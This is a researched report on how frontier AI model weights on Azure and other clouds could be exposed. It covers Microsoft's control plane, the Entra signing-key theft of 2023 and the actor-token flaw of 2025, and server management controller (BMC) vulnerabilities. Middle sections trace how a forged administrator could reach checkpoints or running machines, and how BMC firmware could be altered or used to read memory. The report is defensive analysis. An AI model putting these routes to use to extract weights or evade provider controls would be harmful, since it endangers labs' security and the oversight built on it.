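A request for servers goes first to Azure Resource Manager, the control-plane service that receives commands from every customer of the public Azure cloud. Resource Manager checks the sender's token and permissions, then passes the request to the service that handles that kind of resource. Customers all use the same address, but Azure runs instances of Resource Manager in its regions, so a fault in one region doesn't necessarily stop the others.

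Next, a fabric controller, which is different from a fabric manager, chooses the physical servers. The clearest public diagram is in Microsoft's *Inside Windows Azure* (2016), slides that still use Azure's old name, so the details may have changed. In the diagram, a fabric controller manages a group of servers and their switches and power units. It runs as one primary copy with several replicas, so a crash does not leave the servers unmanaged. It can start an empty server over the network and install an operating system on it.

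The controller then sends orders to a host agent, a program on each server that carries them out. Microsoft draws a trust boundary on the diagram, with the host agent on the trusted side and the agents inside customers' virtual machines on the other.

Each server also has a hypervisor and a "root" virtual machine, which runs Microsoft's host operating system. Microsoft's *Hypervisor security on the Azure fleet* lists the boundaries that the hypervisor enforces between one customer and another, between customers and the host, and between the hypervisor and everything else. On machines reserved for OpenAI, as on Rainier, the boundary with the host matters most, and an ordinary virtual machine does little to stop someone who takes over the host from looking inside it. Confidential computing addresses this problem, and Azure had confidential virtual machines with H100 GPUs in preview by 2024,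 but OpenAI has not said whether it uses anything similar.

On newer servers, Microsoft has moved Azure's management software from the main processor, which runs customers' programs, to a separate controller called Azure Boost. Boost also lets a server join Azure only if Microsoft has approved its security configuration.

| Part of Azure | How far it reaches | What OpenAI can set |
|---|---|---|
| Entra ID (login service) | Global, with a separate directory for each customer | Users, programs and permissions in its own directory |
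| Azure Resource Manager | Global, with instances in the regions | Who may send which requests |
| Fabric controller | A group of servers | Nothing directly |
| Host agent, hypervisor and root virtual machine | One server | Nothing |
| Azure Boost | One server | Nothing |

A hardware fault in the components in the bottom rows stays local, but a bad software release could spread further because Microsoft writes the host software and the Boost firmware for many servers at once. A supercomputer of this size very likely has its own fabric controllers, but they probably run the same code as the others.

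The people who run the chain also serve Azure's other customers. According to Pythian's *Azure platform and network infrastructure security fundamentals*, the operations teams of Azure and of Azure's SQL database service jointly run the production network. Their monitoring software collects logs from the fabric controllers and the host operating systems, and the platform repairs many faults automatically. Microsoft keeps this network separate from its office network and has different IT teams for each. An intruder who tricks an ordinary office worker should therefore still lack direct access to OpenAI's servers, although intruders might also get in through support staff or contractors.

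### What OpenAI ran for itself in 2024

According to Microsoft's *Azure guidance for secure isolation*, Microsoft is generally responsible for rented virtual machines up to the hypervisor, and the customer is responsible for everything above it, including the operating system. In June 2024, OpenAI described its layers above the hypervisor in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*.

At that time, a researcher who needed model weights applied through AccessManager, a service OpenAI had built. An assistant based on GPT-4 suggested a suitably narrow role, more than one person had to approve the request, and the permission expired after a set period. OpenAI used Kubernetes as its orchestrator and wrote rules that limited what each program could do and allowed outgoing connections only to approved destinations. Riskier tasks ran inside an extra layer of isolation.

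Much of this rested on Azure services. OpenAI described Entra ID as its "identity foundation", and Azure authenticated and authorised each user of the storage that held research weights. AccessManager determined who should have access, but Azure made the final check, so anyone who could forge or misuse an Entra token might have bypassed AccessManager's approvers. The risk is realistic, since attackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key in 2023 and a researcher found a serious flaw in Entra's tokens in 2025. The list of approved destinations had a similar gap, because it governed traffic from OpenAI's programs but would not have covered a route through the host or the management network.

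Even a layer that a lab runs itself may share code with other clouds. Cisco (2026), which counts OpenAI among the users of its networking software for Kubernetes, says the same open-source project, Cilium, underlies the managed Kubernetes services of every major cloud provider. A flaw in Cilium could exist in all of these systems, though it would not by itself give an attacker access to OpenAI's cluster.

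OpenAI also reported that an outside consultancy had tried to break into the research environment and that OpenAI's internal team regularly did the same. It did not publish the consultancy's name or the results, and there is no sign that the tests covered Microsoft's side of the boundary.

### What OpenAI wanted from its providers

A month earlier, in *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024), OpenAI had called for six improvements to the infrastructure that AI labs rent or build. One was a guarantee of network and tenant isolation, so that an attacker inside one customer's tenant could not reach weights in another's, and flaws in the provider's technology or procedures would not expose them. OpenAI wanted protection against unauthorised cloud engineers and data centre technicians, and against anyone who steals their credentials or recruits them.

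OpenAI preferred systems that could work without an internet connection, with management networks designed to the same standard. It did not ask for a complete air gap, meaning a system with no outside connections, arguing that the term was too vague and that computers need management, which requires access. It also wanted GPUs with their own cryptographic identities, so that weights would stay encrypted until they reached an approved chip. That would greatly reduce what the fabric controller or a host agent could reveal.

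OpenAI wrote that the measures would require research, investment and commitment, so it evidently didn't think they were fully available at the scale it needed, though Azure may already have had some of them. Tenant isolation has become more important since OpenAI asked for it, because one of the other tenants on the Fairwater network belongs to Microsoft and is building models that compete with OpenAI's.

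### Several clouds after 2024

The 2024 posts describe a lab whose research systems were built on Azure. OpenAI has since expanded beyond Azure. Besides Abilene, it has signed a six-year contract for AMD accelerators with TensorWave, a smaller cloud company. ServerNews' *OpenAI арендует у TensorWave 457 МВт ИИ-мощностей на базе AMD Instinct* describes this as dedicated capacity, with the first of it due in early 2027. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reported a far larger lease in August 2026. OpenAI's job advertisement *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform* describes a team that protects model weights "across multiple cloud environments".

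Using several providers makes an Azure outage less likely to stop all of OpenAI's work. But if the same weights are stored in three clouds, a thief can target the least secure one. The clouds are also not fully independent, since Fairwater and Abilene both run MRC on network hardware from some of the same suppliers. OpenAI has not said whether AccessManager still exists, or whether its logins on the other clouds are still built on Entra.

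Azure and AWS divide control in much the same way: the lab sets permissions and runs its own software, and the provider runs the login service, the control plane and the firmware. AWS has made the stronger public claim about limits on its own staff's access, supported by an outside review of the design and a contract term, and its hypervisor has no login for engineers. Azure's documentation describes a fuller host operating system on every server, though Boost moves Azure closer to the AWS model. Azure also depends on more companies. AWS designed both the accelerators and the management cards in Rainier, but Nvidia supplies the GPUs and much of the network in Microsoft's clusters, so they also run Nvidia firmware that neither the lab nor the cloud provider wrote. OpenAI has disclosed more about its side of the arrangement than Anthropic has about Rainier.

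Microsoft has not said publicly whether OpenAI's requests go through the ordinary Resource Manager, or whether OpenAI receives records of what Microsoft's operators do on its servers. It also hasn't said who can change routes or permissions on the AI WAN, or who holds the keys to any encryption on it. Most importantly, if the Superintelligence Team's jobs and OpenAI's ever run on the same servers in turn, nobody outside the two companies knows what Microsoft erases and checks in between.

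## Microsoft's identity system: the stolen signing key of 2023 and the actor-token flaw of 2025

OpenAI's permissions on Azure depend on Entra ID, the login service it shares with Azure's other customers. Twice in recent years, Microsoft's services have accepted tokens that let an outsider pose as somebody else. In 2023, a Chinese espionage group used forged tokens to read the email of senior US officials. In 2025, a Dutch researcher found a flaw that would have let him become an administrator of almost any organisation that uses Entra, and he reported it to Microsoft.

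### How a service checks a login

The token a user receives at login is a short text that lists the issuer, the user, the user's tenant, the service the token is for and the time it expires. Many tokens also list permissions. The identity service signs the text with a private key. Microsoft publishes the matching public key, which can check a signature but can't produce one, so an email or storage service can check a token without contacting the identity service each time.

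The receiving service should check at least four things:

- The signature comes from a key that is valid for this kind of account.
- The token is for this service and has not expired.
- The token comes from the tenant whose data the user wants.
- The user has permission for this particular action.

Entra generally signs tokens for all its customers with the same small set of keys, so a valid signature shows that Entra issued a token but not which customer it belongs to. To keep customers' data separate, every service must therefore compare the tenant identifier inside the token with the tenant that owns the requested data. If one service omits this check, a user from one tenant may be able to read another tenant's data there.

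The tenant check is also easy to forget. Honest users request only their own organisation's data, so a missing check goes unnoticed unless someone deliberately requests another organisation's data.

Most of these tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. A thief who copies one, perhaps from a file that a customer sent to a support desk, can use it until it expires, while a thief with the private key can make new tokens at will.

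### How a consumer key opened business mailboxes

The fullest account of the 2023 intrusion is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a panel of US officials and industry experts, interviewed 20 organisations, including Microsoft and other large cloud providers.

Microsoft runs one identity system for consumers, designed more than twenty years ago, and another, Entra, for organisations. Entra replaced its signing keys automatically, but Microsoft staff replaced the consumer keys by hand, and not often. In 2021 this manual work contributed to a major cloud outage, and Microsoft stopped replacing the consumer keys altogether. A key from 2016 that Microsoft had meant to retire in March 2021 stayed valid, and nothing alerted the responsible teams to its age. Microsoft had reduced the risk of another outage by accepting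 a larger risk from a stolen key, apparently without comparing the two risks.

A consumer key still should not have worked on business email. At customers' request, Microsoft had published the public keys of its consumer and business systems at a single address, but it had not properly updated the software libraries that check tokens. As a result, some applications, including Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, accepted a signature from either system.

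Microsoft calls the group that exploited this Storm-0558. It has been active since about 2000, and investigators link it to the Chinese government. Google linked at least one entity tied to the group to both the 2009 attack on Google and dozens of other companies and the 2011 theft of secrets behind RSA's SecurID login codes. The 2009 attackers looked for the engineers who wrote login software and the places where companies kept their keys.

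By 15 May 2023, Storm-0558 was reading Exchange Online mailboxes with tokens it had signed using the 2016 key. It may have started earlier, because Microsoft based that date on logs it normally kept for only 30 days.

The US State Department was the first to notice the intrusion. Its security team had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that compared the programs opening each mailbox with the ones that usually did. The team spotted other anomalies on 15 June, the alert went off the next day, and the department called Microsoft. The alert relied on a log that was available to the department only because it paid for a premium licence. Few if any of the other victims had that licence, so Microsoft had not collected the same records for them and could not provide them afterwards.

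Microsoft first assumed that the group had stolen passwords or infected devices. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre made the same assumption and spent two days collecting victims' phones and other devices. On 26 June, Microsoft realised that its identity system had never issued the tokens. The Board says Microsoft cancelled the key on 24 June, two days before that discovery, but does not explain why the cancellation came first. By 27 June, Microsoft had also cleared stored copies of credentials derived from the key. Storm-0558 went back to phishing the same people, which suggests that these measures worked.

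The group had entered the mailboxes of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. Its victims included US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, Ambassador to China Nicholas Burns and Congressman Don Bacon. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Outside the United States, it entered mailboxes at four government bodies, three companies and four educational institutions.

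These numbers are small, given that the key and the validation flaw together gave access to essentially any Exchange Online account. Microsoft thinks Storm-0558 chose few targets to avoid detection. The key could also have given access to some other applications that relied on Microsoft logins, because they either accepted consumer accounts by design or checked tokens badly.

### What Microsoft could not establish

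Microsoft never found out how or when Storm-0558 got the key. It drew up 46 hypotheses, including a corrupt insider and a quantum computer powerful enough to break the encryption. Nine months after the discovery, it was still investigating them.

In September 2023, Microsoft explained how Storm-0558 had probably obtained the key. By its account, the consumer signing system crashed in April 2021, and the key was included in the crash dump, a file of the computer's memory contents. Staff moved the file from the isolated signing network to a debugging system on the corporate network, where Storm-0558 used an engineer's account.

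The engineer whose account Storm-0558 used worked for Affirmed Networks, a company Microsoft bought in 2020. The group had probably compromised his computer before the purchase. Microsoft gave him corporate credentials, and the group copied one of his login tokens and used it between April and August 2021 to search for documents about Azure's management and identity systems.

But Microsoft had never found a crash dump containing the key. It told the Board this in November 2023 but corrected its public statement only on 12 March 2024, after the Board had asked about it repeatedly. Its leading hypothesis was still that an operational error let the key leave the signing system and that the group found it through the engineer's account. It had no logs to prove that, and no direct evidence connecting the 2021 intrusion with the one in 2023. It also could not rule out that the group had taken other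 keys.

The Board considered this uncertainty worse than the loss of the key, because a company that doesn't know how an intruder got in can't be sure it has closed that route. Microsoft's later repairs have the same weakness. Its security chief, Charlie Bell, said in April 2025 that they addressed the methods "that we suspect" the group had used (The Hacker News, *Microsoft Secures MSA Signing*, 2025).

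### What the Review Board concluded

The Board found that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It based this mainly on Microsoft's series of avoidable errors, its reliance on a customer to detect the theft, and the months it took to correct its explanation. The Board also pointed to a separate intrusion that Microsoft disclosed in January 2024, in which Russian intelligence reached executives' email and later some source code and internal systems.

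Much of what the Board knew about Microsoft's internal systems came from Microsoft, but there is little reason to doubt it, since the facts were mostly embarrassing to the company. The comparison with other providers is less certain because the Board relied largely on briefings from those companies and did not test their systems.

According to those briefings, the competitors had learned more from the 2009 attacks. Google records many of its tokens in a database when it issues them, so a token with no entry must be a forgery. In AWS's main request system, each customer program signs each request with a key derived for a narrow purpose instead of using a bearer token, and the signature authorises only that action. Oracle gives every customer its own key pair. Keys can still be stolen under these designs, but a single stolen key would give access to much less.

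The Board recommended that all providers adopt such measures, replace keys automatically and often (monthly, for example), store keys in isolation and use common software to check tokens. Monthly replacement alone would have made a key stolen in 2021 useless long before 2023.

### The actor-token flaw

Attackers could exploit the 2025 flaw without stealing a key. Mollema explains in *One Token to rule them all* that Microsoft's services sometimes have to act on behalf of a user. If an employee creates a group in Exchange, for example, Exchange may also need to change the organisation's directory. The services did this with an undocumented credential called an actor token. Entra signs the actor token, which entitles the service holding it to act as other users in the same tenant. The service then fills in the user's name without getting another signature or contacting Entra.

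An actor token lasts 24 hours, and nobody can revoke it before then. It also bypasses Conditional Access, the rules customers set for logins, such as requiring staff to use a company laptop. Entra makes no log entry when it issues an actor token or when a service uses one to impersonate somebody. Mollema thinks Microsoft should never have used this design.

These weaknesses were already serious within one tenant. They also allowed access to other tenants because the Azure AD Graph API, an old interface for reading and changing directories, did not check that the impersonated user belonged to the tenant the actor token came from.

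Mollema, founder of the security company Outsider Security, found the missing check while preparing conference talks on actor tokens. With a token from his own test tenant, he could act in another tenant as a Global Administrator, the most powerful role in a directory. He confirmed this only in tenants he had permission to use. He estimated that an attacker could have moved between tenants through the guest accounts that organisations often give each other's staff, and within minutes gathered the information needed to take over most of the world's tenants. His estimate is an extrapolation, though the individual steps worked. He thought national clouds, which have their own signing keys, were probably out of reach from the public cloud.

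Microsoft repaired the flaw quickly:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 July | Mollema reports the flaw and Microsoft opens a case |
| 15 July | He adds details of the impact; Microsoft asks him to stop testing |
| 17 July | Microsoft installs a fix worldwide |
| 23 July | Microsoft confirms that the fix works |
| 6 August | Microsoft stops customers' credentials from obtaining actor tokens for the old API |
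| 4 September | Microsoft publishes the flaw as CVE-2025-55241 |
| 17 September | Mollema publishes his account |

Microsoft gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10 in the public record, MITRE's *Azure Entra ID Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025). The record's description only repeats its title. Customers had nothing to install, and they learned from Mollema how exposed they had been two months after the repair.

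The two cases required very different resources. Storm-0558 needed a secret that Microsoft was supposed to guard and probably years of preparation. Finding the actor-token flaw took an expert, but Mollema told The Stack, a technology news site, that anyone who knew about it could easily have obtained a suitable token from a trial account. RAND expected broken authentication schemes in general to follow this pattern.

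### No sign of abuse, and few logs to search

Tom Gallagher of Microsoft's security response centre told The Stack that the company had found no evidence that anyone had abused the flaw. Mollema reports the same finding without disputing it. Neither says how long the flaw had existed or which internal records Microsoft searched.

This assurance is weaker if an attacker only read data. The old API did not log read requests, apart from a limited preview of such logging that Mollema had not seen in any tenant. An intruder could have copied an organisation's list of staff, groups, roles, programs and permissions, and even recovery keys for encrypted laptops, without leaving a record the customer could find. Microsoft may have had enough network data to notice reading on a large scale, but it would have had much more trouble recognising one careful intruder.

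Changes to a directory usually left an entry in the customer's audit log. The entry named the impersonated administrator, so it would have looked like ordinary work, but it also contained the display name of a Microsoft service such as Exchange. Mollema published a search query for this odd combination. A lab that kept its old logs could have run it on entries from the months before July 2025 instead of relying on Microsoft.

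The absence of evidence is therefore fairly reassuring about a mass takeover of tenants, but much less so about a spy looking up who at a lab could access the model weights.

### From a forged administrator to the weights

No public account connects either flaw with an attack on an AI cluster. In 2023 the attackers used forged tokens to read email, and the Board gives no example of a forged token working on Azure's control plane. Stolen email could still reveal a lab's training methods.

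The actor-token flaw could have brought an intruder closer to the cluster than the stolen key did. Mollema points out that a Global Administrator can take control of the tenant's Azure subscriptions, the accounts that contain its machines and storage. An intruder who became a Global Administrator in a lab's tenant could have created a new account, granted it the necessary roles and logged in to Azure normally. The logs would have recorded these changes, but under a real administrator's name.

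That would probably have been enough to stop the work, because a subscription owner can normally delete machines, remove colleagues' access, and delete any checkpoints the lab hasn't locked against deletion. Reading the weights requires another step, which an attacker could try in three obvious places.

One is the storage that holds the checkpoints. If the lab relies on Azure's standard encryption, the storage service decrypts files for anyone with permission to read them. The intruder could grant that permission, and could also loosen a network rule that blocked outside connections. At 10 gigabits per second, a one-terabyte model would take about 13 minutes to copy, so a lab that reviews its logs every morning would find out too late.

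If the lab encrypts the files with its own keys, the intruder needs those keys too. Storing them in Azure's key management service offers limited protection, because the service also identifies its users through Entra and an administrator can often change who may use a key. If the lab encrypts checkpoints before uploading them and keeps the keys in its own hardware, an intruder posing as an Azure administrator gets only unreadable files.

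The remaining place is a running machine, where the weights must be readable for the chips to use them. Azure lets authorised customers run commands inside their virtual machines, replace disks and start new machines on the same network. An intruder with this access could install a program alongside the lab's own. Attestation can limit this by withholding keys from unapproved software, but only if the intruder can't use the same forged login to change the list of approved software.

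The following table is an inference from how such controls usually work, since OpenAI has not published its current arrangements.

| Lab's control | What the final decision rests on | Effect on a forged administrator |
|---|---|---|
| Two-factor login and Conditional Access | Entra | Little, since a forged token skips the login |
| Approval by several people before access to weights | The lab's software, but Azure enforces the result | Little, if an administrator can grant the role directly |
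| Azure rules that block outgoing connections | Azure's control plane, using Entra | Delays the intruder and may raise an alarm |
| Keys in Azure's key service | Usually Entra roles | Adds a step; stops an intruder only if other safeguards block the change |
| Encryption before upload, with keys in the lab's hardware | The lab | Protects stored checkpoints but not weights in use |
| Attestation checked by the lab's own key server | The chip's evidence and the lab's rules | Stops unapproved software from getting the key |
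| Copies of audit logs outside Azure | The lab | Doesn't stop theft; preserves evidence and can trigger a fast response |

The controls a lab runs itself only help if they are separate from Microsoft's identity system. If engineers log in to the lab's own key server through Entra, an attacker who can impersonate an Entra administrator may be able to log in too. The same applies to an orchestrator that accepts Entra logins, even if the lab runs it on its own machines.

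The 2025 flaw worked on any Entra tenant in the public cloud, so putting the cluster in a separate tenant with very few users would not have protected it. Doing so is still a sensible precaution against ordinary password theft.

Independence from Entra also has risks. A lab that loses its encryption keys can no longer read its checkpoints, and a training job can't restart after a crash while the key server is down. Microsoft stopped replacing its consumer keys after a similar reliability problem, so a lab that builds its own system may not do better.

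### What Microsoft has repaired

After the 2023 intrusion, Microsoft revoked the stolen key, fixed the flawed validation and replaced its other signing keys. Its larger rebuilding work is part of the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme that began in November 2023.

According to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025), the company announced in September 2024 that it had moved the signing keys of both identity systems into hardware security modules, which use a key internally and are built not to release it. Both systems now replace their keys automatically. By April 2025, Microsoft had also moved the consumer signing service to confidential virtual machines and had started moving Entra's. By its November 2025 report, about 95% of Entra's signing machines had moved.

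These measures make a repeat of the key theft much harder, but they would not have stopped the actor-token flaw, because Entra signed those tokens itself. The measures that would have helped with that flaw concern how services check tokens. The table's last column follows Microsoft's own progress figures, and the two middle columns are inferences.

| Repair | Against the 2023 theft | Against the 2025 flaw | Reported state |
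|---|---|---|---|
| Keys in hardware, with automatic replacement | Strong | None | Announced September 2024 |
| Signing on confidential virtual machines | Strong | None | About 95% of Entra's signing machines, November 2025 |
| Standard libraries for checking tokens | Strong, if the library itself is right | Strong, if the old API had used one that checks tenants | More than 94% of Entra tokens inside Microsoft, November 2025 |
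| Checking tokens against a record of those issued | Strong | Partial, since the actor token was genuine | High coverage for critical tokens, November 2025 |
| Separate keys for smaller groups of users or systems | Limits the damage | Depends on how the keys are divided | In place for many types of key, November 2025 |

The 94% figure counts tokens, not services, so an old interface that handles few requests barely affects it, and the 2025 flaw was in an old interface. A standard library also concentrates risk, because a mistake in it can affect every service that uses it. Microsoft's shared libraries contributed to the 2023 incident. On balance, it is still better for services to share one library that many experts inspect than to rely on dozens of forgotten implementations.

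Microsoft is also removing the kind of broad internal access that actor tokens provide. *Enhancing Microsoft 365 security by eliminating high-privilege access* (Kannan, 2025) described this work six days before Mollema reported the actor-token flaw. Kannan, one of Microsoft's deputy security chiefs, wrote that the company had dealt with more than 1,000 high-privilege application scenarios. According to Microsoft's November 2025 figures, the programme to reduce this access was 78% complete. Mollema complained that Microsoft had not disclosed how many services still used actor tokens, and that number can't be worked out from the percentage because the total is unpublished. The August 2025 change stopped customers' credentials from obtaining actor tokens for the old API, but Microsoft's internal services could still obtain them.

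The newest figures are from July 2026. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) says that three of the programme's objectives have reached their target, three are nearly complete and twelve have made significant progress. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that the company has shut down 1.4 million unused applications and that "cross-boundary credential isolation" has reached 98.7%, up from about 94% in April 2025. The percentage measures progress in removing secrets that an intruder could use to cross from one Microsoft tenant or environment into another. Microsoft took all of these measurements itself, and they mostly describe how far it has installed a safeguard, not whether an outsider has tried to defeat it.

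Microsoft has taken longer than planned to retire the Azure AD Graph API. In *Action required*, a post on Microsoft's Entra blog, krbash (2024) warned customers that their programs would lose access in February 2025 unless they requested an extension, which would last until 30 June. If that deadline had held, most customer programs would have lost access two weeks before Mollema's report, although Microsoft's internal services might have kept theirs. But in late June 2025, in *Important Update*, krbash (2025) moved the cut-off to early September and noted that some Microsoft applications might still use the API. In June 2026, Microsoft's guidance for developers still described the API as "in a phased retirement cycle". That guidance may be out of date, but Microsoft does not appear to have announced that it has switched the API off.

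## Server management controllers: from Cloudborne in 2019 to the OpenBMC flaws of 2026

A cloud provider needs the baseboard management controllers (BMCs) on its servers' boards to start, repair and update the machines. A lab therefore can't take them out of the provider's control, though it can move its encryption keys and some of its logins out of the provider's identity system. Anyone who logs in to a BMC controls the server at a level below the lab's own software.

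A BMC has its own processor, memory, storage and operating system. It starts as soon as the server has mains power, before the server itself boots. Moore (2026), in *Lights Out*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, listed what a single login gives an administrator:

- control of the server's power;
- its screen, keyboard and mouse, and its text console;
- a virtual disk, which the server treats as if someone had plugged in a USB stick;
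- the ability to update firmware.

The virtual disk lets a technician remotely reinstall the operating system on a server that no longer boots. An intruder could use it to start the server with a different operating system, and then none of the lab's software, including its logging, would run.

Stopping the work is the easiest of the four harms to cause through a BMC, since it takes only a power command. Someone who controls the BMC can also alter the code through the virtual disk or the firmware. The BMC's sensors also reveal some metadata, because temperatures and power use probably show when a large training run starts.

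Reading the weights is harder. Restarting a server normally clears its memory, so an intruder who restarts one must look for weights or passwords on its disks. The intruder can instead read the memory while the server runs. The specification for IPMI, a common BMC protocol, allows a BMC "full access to system memory and I/O space", as Schneier (2013) noted in *The Eavesdropping System in Your Computer*. In 2019, researchers used an HPE controller to recover the NotPetya malware's keys from the memory of a locked server, and another researcher read memory through a Dell controller. Moore found this harder on Supermicro servers, partly because a server's settings can restrict which devices may reach its memory. These attacks read main memory, and Moore does not claim to have reached the accelerators' own memory, which holds most of the weights during training.

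A large cluster has many of these controllers. OpenAI's GB300 cluster on Azure runs 18 virtual machines in each of its 64 racks. Each virtual machine has four GPUs, which suggests there is one per compute tray, the drawer that holds a server. If each tray has one BMC, the cluster has 18 × 64 = 1,152 BMCs. The total is probably higher, because switches and some network cards have controllers too. If each of Project Rainier's servers has a BMC, that cluster has about 31,000.

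### Two ways in and two protocols

Administrators normally reach a BMC over the management network. Ideally, the BMC has its own port for this, with its own cable and access rules. On many servers, though, it can share the port that carries the server's ordinary traffic. Kerner, who reported on Moore's research for Network World, explains that such a BMC can join the ordinary network by accident after its settings reset. Moore thinks mistakes of this kind explain why tens of thousands of BMCs are on the public internet.

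The other way in is through the server itself. Many BMCs have an internal channel for commands from the server's operating system, and it requires no BMC password. Anyone with full administrator rights on the server can use the channel to create a BMC account or rewrite the BMC's firmware. (Moore also describes a third route, through a counterfeit or faulty part on the server's board.)

The internal channel is a particular problem on bare-metal servers, which customers rent whole, without a provider's hypervisor underneath. These customers have full administrator rights from the first day, so a malicious one could take over the BMC and then try to enter the management network through it. According to Moore, bare-metal providers disable the channel.

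Two protocols carry most BMC commands. The older is the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI), whose login procedure dates from 2004. The newer, Redfish, works like a web service over an encrypted connection.

IPMI 2.0 has a design flaw, public since 2013 as CVE-2013-4786. During a login, the BMC sends out a hash of the account's password before authenticating the user. An attacker can test guesses against that hash on another computer, so the BMC records no failed logins and never locks the account. The flaw is part of the specification, and Dell tells its customers that no patch exists. Operators can turn IPMI off, restrict access to it or choose passwords too long to guess. Moore recommends using only Redfish, though he found flaws in that too.

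### Cloudborne: firmware that outlasted its customer

In 2019 the firmware security company Eclypsium tested whether one bare-metal customer could leave something behind on a server for the next customer. It chose SoftLayer, IBM's bare-metal service, for practical reasons, including easy access to the hardware, according to SecurityWeek. Some of IBM's servers had Supermicro BMCs whose firmware had known vulnerabilities.

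Eclypsium's team rented a server, made a small change to its BMC firmware and returned the server. The team then rented the same machine through a different account, as The Register (2019) described. The altered firmware had survived IBM's cleaning process. Eclypsium called the problem Cloudborne. One of its vice-presidents told Data Center Knowledge that it could happen at any cloud provider because the industry was largely ignoring firmware.

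On 25 February 2019, IBM published a bulletin confirming that on some server models a customer could overwrite the BMC firmware, return the server and use the altered firmware to attack the next customer. Symmetrical Data Security's *Vulnerability involving IBM Cloud Baseboard Management Controller (BMC) Firmware* (2019) appears to reproduce the bulletin. IBM added that other providers offered the same models, and that a BMC has limited processing power and memory. It reportedly responded by reinstalling BMC firmware. According to Tech Monitor, Eclypsium said on the morning of 26 February that it still had unauthorised access to IBM's hardware. IBM may not have reached every server by then, only a day after the bulletin.

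Reinstalling firmware is the right remedy, but it isn't always enough, because the BMC itself normally carries out the update and reports which version it is running. Moore cites iLOBleed, malware that researchers found in HPE controllers in 2021. It faked firmware updates to stay in place, and it could erase the server's disks on command. To be sure that a BMC is clean, a provider needs to check or rewrite its storage using hardware that the BMC can't influence. AWS's Nitro design does this with a separate card that checks the BMC's firmware before the server starts.

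Cloudborne matters more to a lab if other customers have used its servers. Eclypsium's *The Missing Security Primer for Bare Metal Cloud Services* (2019) warned that a rented server could have had dozens of earlier "owners" with direct control of the hardware. Servers in a newly built cluster such as Rainier have probably had none. But technicians replace faulty servers, and a replacement may come from a pool that other customers have used. The risk would be greater at Microsoft's Fairwater sites if servers there pass from one user to another.

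A customer may also be able to reach a BMC through the provider's own software. OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) describes a flaw in Ironic, an open-source program for setting up physical servers. The flaw let someone who had permission only to deploy a server send commands of their choice to its BMC. A provider using Ironic could therefore have let customers' commands through even if it had isolated the management network correctly.

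### The AMI flaw that attackers used

Cloudborne was a test by researchers, but in June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, confirmed for the first time that attackers were exploiting a flaw in BMC firmware. The flaw, CVE-2024-54085, is in MegaRAC, firmware that AMI supplies to server makers. Eclypsium had disclosed it in March 2025.

The flaw, an authentication bypass in MegaRAC's Redfish interface, gives an attacker full administrative access without a password. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* says an attacker could install hidden malware, damage hardware by raising its voltage, or keep servers restarting until someone goes to the building. The restarts would be especially disruptive on a training cluster, where a fault in a few servers can hold up a job running on thousands.

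NIST, the US standards agency, lists AMI's own firmware and several NetApp storage products as affected. BMC flaws often spread this way because one supplier writes the code and equipment makers build it into their products. Each maker then has to release its own update. SecurityWeek noted that the flaw resembled one that Eclypsium had found in the same firmware in 2023. It was unclear whether AMI's fix for the earlier flaw was incomplete.

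CISA added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on 25 June 2025 and gave federal agencies until 16 July to deal with it. It was the first BMC flaw on the list, but attackers had used others before. Moore mentions ransomware in 2018 and iLOBleed, which had been in HPE controllers since about 2020. Eclypsium names no victims of the AMI flaw and does not describe the attacks, so their scale is unclear. No public evidence links them to an AI cluster. Eclypsium sells tools that find such flaws, so its more dramatic scenarios warrant some caution, but CISA's listing independently supports the central claim.

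### What Moore found in 2026

Moore, a founder of the network-scanning company runZero, had worked on the IPMI flaws of 2013. In August 2026 he presented a much broader search. He collected 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors and used several AI models to look for flaws in the code. He tested the promising leads on emulated controllers and nine physical servers, but most leads were wrong.

The AI models processed 38 billion tokens (fragments of text) in about a month. Developing working attacks used only 6% of those tokens, and measuring how many devices were vulnerable used half. When Moore gave eight models the same piece of HPE's code, all eight found some of the flaws, but only one found certain others. Attackers can buy access to similar models, so they may be able to repeat much of this work.

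He confirmed 123 vulnerabilities across 31 vendors and rated 9 of them critical and 14 high. He also drafted 35 security advisories, which cover eight vendors. Readers of press reports that mention both 123 vulnerabilities and eight vendors may wrongly conclude that all 123 belong to those eight. Most of the flaws require a valid login. The serious exceptions are four combinations of flaws, in three vendors' firmware, that give administrator access to an attacker without a login. TechSpot points out that such an attacker can then use the flaws that require one.

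Moore groups the flaws into seven classes. Two are forms of injection, which leaves six kinds to explain:

- Errors in tracking a login, so that an incomplete login counts as a complete one.
- Checks that depend on the incoming message, so that the sender can decide whether they apply.
- Injection, where the BMC runs text from a request as a command. This affects Redfish and other modern interfaces too.
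- Built-in keys and passwords that are the same in many devices. Moore counted 13,669 devices with a private key that anyone could extract from published firmware.
- Mistakes in calculating lengths, which can let an attacker overwrite the BMC's memory.
- Denial of service, which makes the BMC stop responding.

The most important flaws for large clouds are in OpenBMC, an open-source firmware project. According to Kerner, OpenBMC is used in Supermicro's newest servers and Nvidia's BlueField network cards, and by Intel, Google and other very large cloud providers. One of the flaws lets an attacker log in as any user without the password. On 15 September, another runZero post, *Lights Out* (todb, 2026), disclosed critical flaws in how OpenBMC handles IPMI. Some allow attackers to bypass authentication, and others allow privilege escalation, which turns a limited account into a more powerful one.

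OpenBMC had a similar problem in 2021, when Google's security researchers found an authentication bypass with the maximum severity score of 10. The project fixed it. The discovery is evidence that at least one large provider examines the code carefully, but serious flaws remained in the same component for another five years despite that scrutiny.

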